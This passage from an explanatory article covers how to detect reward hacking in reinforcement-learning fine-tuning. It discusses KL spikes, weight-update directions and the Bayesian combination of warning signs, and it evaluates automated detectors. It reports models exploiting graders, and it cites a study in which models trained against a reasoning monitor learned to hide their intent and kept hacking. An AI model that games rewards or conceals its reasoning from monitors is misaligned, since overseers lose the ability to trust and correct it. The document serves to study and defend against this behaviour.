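Real training also moves the model in ways that don't affect the reward, so the actual figure will usually be higher. Gao and colleagues point out that small, well-aimed changes can alter behaviour a great deal, and that large changes can leave both the proxy and reference scores unchanged. In their reinforcement learning runs, a penalty on KL divergence worked much like stopping early and gave no measurable improvement in the reference score at a given KL distance.

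Verma treats a spike as a possible sign of either instability or reward hacking. If the model now gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the starting model gave it one in a million, that token alone adds 13.7 to the sum. An oversized update that makes the model write gibberish produces many such tokens. Falling reward at the same step suggests instability. If reward rises instead, the model may have found an exploit, as when Zhao and colleagues' model collapsed into stock openers. It may also have learned an unfamiliar format or method.

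### The direction of weight updates

KL divergence doesn't measure the direction in which a model has moved. Deng, Huang and colleagues looked for that direction in the weights. At steps 20 and 80, they subtracted the starting weights from the current ones. They then used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components ordered by size, to find the main direction of change in each weight matrix. Finally, they measured how similar the directions at the two steps were. A similarity of 1 means that the direction was the same at both steps, and 0 means that the two directions were at right angles.

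In the clean run, the average similarity was about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) for nearly every type of weight matrix. In the hacking run it was roughly 0.2 lower, at about 0.6 (53 degrees), and in some of the worst layers it fell below 0.1 (above about 84 degrees). Using the five largest components instead of one gave the same pattern.

The comparison used one small model with one loophole, and it doesn't report the spread between repeated runs. The ordinary hacking run had nearly reached its maximum reward by step 50, so a measurement at step 80 would have confirmed that hacking had taken over rather than predicted it. The comparison also doesn't include an honest run with a sudden jump in reward. A model that discovers a new skill between steps 20 and 80 may also change direction, and customers would most need to distinguish that case from exploitation.

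A second experiment supports the idea that direction matters. The researchers took a few supervised training steps on clean data, recorded their main directions, and then restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes through the data, the restricted models still scored 0.51 to 0.53 on problems without the loophole, compared with zero for ordinary training. Customers of hosted training services usually can't do this because it requires access to the weights and control of the updates.

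The restriction also makes the measurement less useful for detecting exploitation, because high similarity is no longer independent evidence of honest learning once training forces updates to follow a trusted direction. In their survey, Wang, Tian and colleagues warn more generally that a diagnostic loses value when it feeds back into training, as a penalty or a stopping rule, because it comes under the same optimization pressure as the reward. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning learned to hide their intent and kept hacking.

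Using the independent score to choose a checkpoint applies much weaker pressure, but it still inflates the chosen checkpoint's score. Suppose ten checkpoints have the same true quality and each score has an independent standard error of 0.04. The highest-scoring one will appear, on average, about 0.06 better than it is. A customer who selects a checkpoint this way should test it again on prompts that played no part in the choice.

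### Combining the signs

No single measurement settles the matter, but Bayes' rule gives a way to add them up. It multiplies the odds of exploitation by how much more often a sign appears in exploited runs than in honest ones:

new odds = old odds × (share of exploited runs with the sign / share of honest runs with the sign)

Suppose, using invented rates, that 10% of a customer's runs exploit the grader, and that a reward jump appears in 70% of exploiting runs and 20% of honest ones. Of 1,000 runs, 100 exploit the grader and 70 of those show a jump, as do 180 of the 900 honest runs. So 70 of the 250 runs with a jump, or 28%, exploit the grader.

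The customer then finds that the independent score is falling. Suppose that, among runs that have already jumped, the score falls in 60% of exploited runs and 3% of honest ones. That leaves 42 exploited runs and 5.4 honest ones, so the probability of exploitation rises to 42 / 47.4, or about 89%. If the score had not been falling, the probability would have dropped to about 14%, still above the original 10%.

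The probability is high mainly because the independent score appears to fall in only 3% of honest runs. With a small or badly matched test, that rate might be 15%, and the same finding would raise the probability to only about 61%.

Because signs often share a cause, the rates for the falling score apply to runs that have already jumped. A rising pass rate produces the jump and then the plateau, shrinks the variance within groups, and can narrow the difference between easy and hard prompts. If a customer gave each of the first three signs the same rates of 70% and 20% and multiplied them as if they were independent, the probability would climb from 10% to 83%. But if every run that jumps also levels off and loses variance, the two later signs add no evidence, and the correct figure remains 28%.

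When two signs partly overlap, the second adds some evidence, but less than it would if they were independent. Suppose that, among runs with a jump, 90% of exploited runs and 75% of honest ones later level off near the maximum. The plateau multiplies the odds of exploitation by 1.2, raising its probability from 28% to 32%. An expert review adds more evidence because its result can differ between runs with the same reward curve.

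Few measured rates are available to replace these invented ones. The closest are from Wang, Hao and colleagues, who tested automated detectors that were given prompts, answers and total scores from the training logs, but not the separate rubric score. Their best agent detected exploitation in all six exploited runs and placed its onset an average of 20 steps from the reference onset. Two simpler monitors, which examined three answers at each of 16 steps without comparing steps, each missed three of the six runs.

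The detector caught all six exploited runs, which is encouraging, but a detector that catches only 61% of exploited runs would do the same about one time in 20. The test included no honest runs, so it gives no false-alarm rate. Adding the two settings in which exploitation never took hold would have helped little, because a detector that raises false alarms in 78% of honest runs has about a 5% chance of raising none in either.

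The *SimHack* data could eventually provide some error rates for the reward curves, since Deng and colleagues recorded rewards and hacking labels at every step and plan to release them. But every run had an open loophole, so the data are better suited to measuring misses than false alarms. To support a false-alarm rate below 3% with 95% confidence, a researcher would need about 100 honest runs with no alarms. If each used as much compute as the larger *SimHack* runs, they would take around 4,900 hours on an A100, and the researcher would still have to check that they were honest.
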